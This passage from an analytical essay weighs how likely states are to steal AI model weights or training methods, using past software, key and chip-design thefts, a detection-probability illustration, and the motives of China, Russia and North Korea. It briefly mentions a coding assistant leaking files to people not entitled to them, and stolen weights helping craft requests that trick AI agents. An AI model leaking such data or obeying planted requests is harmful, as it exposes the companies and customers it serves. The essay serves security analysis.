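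The developers' own AI tools could also leak information. A coding assistant with access to a company's files may answer questions about projects that the person asking is not supposed to see.

Network intrusions are therefore a poor guide to how often training methods leak. Linwei Ding, the convicted Google engineer, didn't need to hack anything.

### Are software companies the right comparison?

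The rarity of complete source code thefts is weak evidence of how many states would want to steal model weights. Intruders reportedly took a complete code base in only one of the 34 intrusions counted earlier, but most of the software companies sold their working programs to anyone who would pay. An intruder who wanted a copy of BIG-IP could buy one, and so had a reason to steal its source code only to study or change it. Weights are more like a finished program that the maker never hands over.

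Thefts of secret keys and chip designs may be closer comparisons for model weights. SIM keys and RSA's login seeds were secret and ready to use, and intelligence services worked hard to get them. Chip designs were also secret and could help a rival make the product, but the rival needed a factory. Someone with stolen weights would have the product and need only computers to run it. Both comparisons suggest that states would want weights more than they wanted complete source code.

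The software cases are still useful for understanding the risks to the rest of an AI developer's network. Like any other technology company, an AI developer has staff email, login systems and customers, and intruders have sought those for twenty years, usually to reach somebody else. Weights would help less directly with that, mainly by making it easier to find requests that trick an AI agent inside a customer's systems.

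### What undetected theft changes

No government, company or court has confirmed that a state stole a leading developer's weights. This is more reassuring if a theft would probably have been detected. Suppose an investigator starts with a 20 per cent estimate of the chance that a state has copied a developer's weights. If the developer's monitoring would detect 90 per cent of such thefts, finding none lowers the estimate to about 2 per cent. Suppose the investigator also starts at 20 per cent for training methods, but monitoring would detect only 10 per cent of those thefts. Finding none would then lower the estimate only slightly, to about 18 per cent.

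These percentages are invented, since nobody outside the companies knows how good their monitoring is. But they illustrate why finding no evidence of theft should be stronger reassurance about weights than about methods, provided the developer monitors the machines that store the weights. Outsiders also have to trust the developer to announce what it finds, and OpenAI did not announce the 2023 breach of its forum.

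The use of a stolen model might never reveal the theft. A company that sold access to the model could expose itself, but a government that ran it only on its own computers would give outsiders no reason to investigate.

Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. The article gives no evidence for the figure. Even if he is right, a spy on the staff might not have access to the weights, but could probably learn something about training methods.

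### China, Russia and North Korea

China has the most reason to want both weights and methods, because its companies could use either. It was also blamed in all five cases where intruders took designs or code, but how much is unknown. CrowdStrike's *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* (2026) describes AI as a likely target because China wants to become self-sufficient in technology. That assessment is an inference from Chinese policy, and CrowdStrike's summary describes no theft of weights. The summary also reports that one Chinese group repeatedly targeted technology companies' mail systems, which may have given it access to government communications. A Chinese intruder at an AI developer might therefore be seeking officials' communications, while Chinese companies learn from the developer's models through distillation.

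Russian groups have mostly looked for information about governments, access to customers and ways to cause disruption. No Russian company is among the leading AI developers, so Russia would struggle to use stolen training methods. Finished weights would be easier to use, and hacking groups might want a model that no American company can monitor. An intruder seeking to cause damage could instead tamper with training data, which Thiergart and colleagues list as a threat.

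North Korean groups mostly want money, and weights are much harder to turn into money than cryptocurrency because the thief would have to find a buyer willing to risk discovery. Extortion seems more likely than a sale, since North Korean programmers have allegedly already threatened to publish their employers' code. The groups might also want a model without safeguards to help them rob exchanges, but they can download a slightly older one for free.

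The United States has less reason to steal Chinese weights, because most of China's leading developers publish theirs. U.S. intelligence agencies may still want to know how those companies trained their models, where they got their chips and what they plan to release next.
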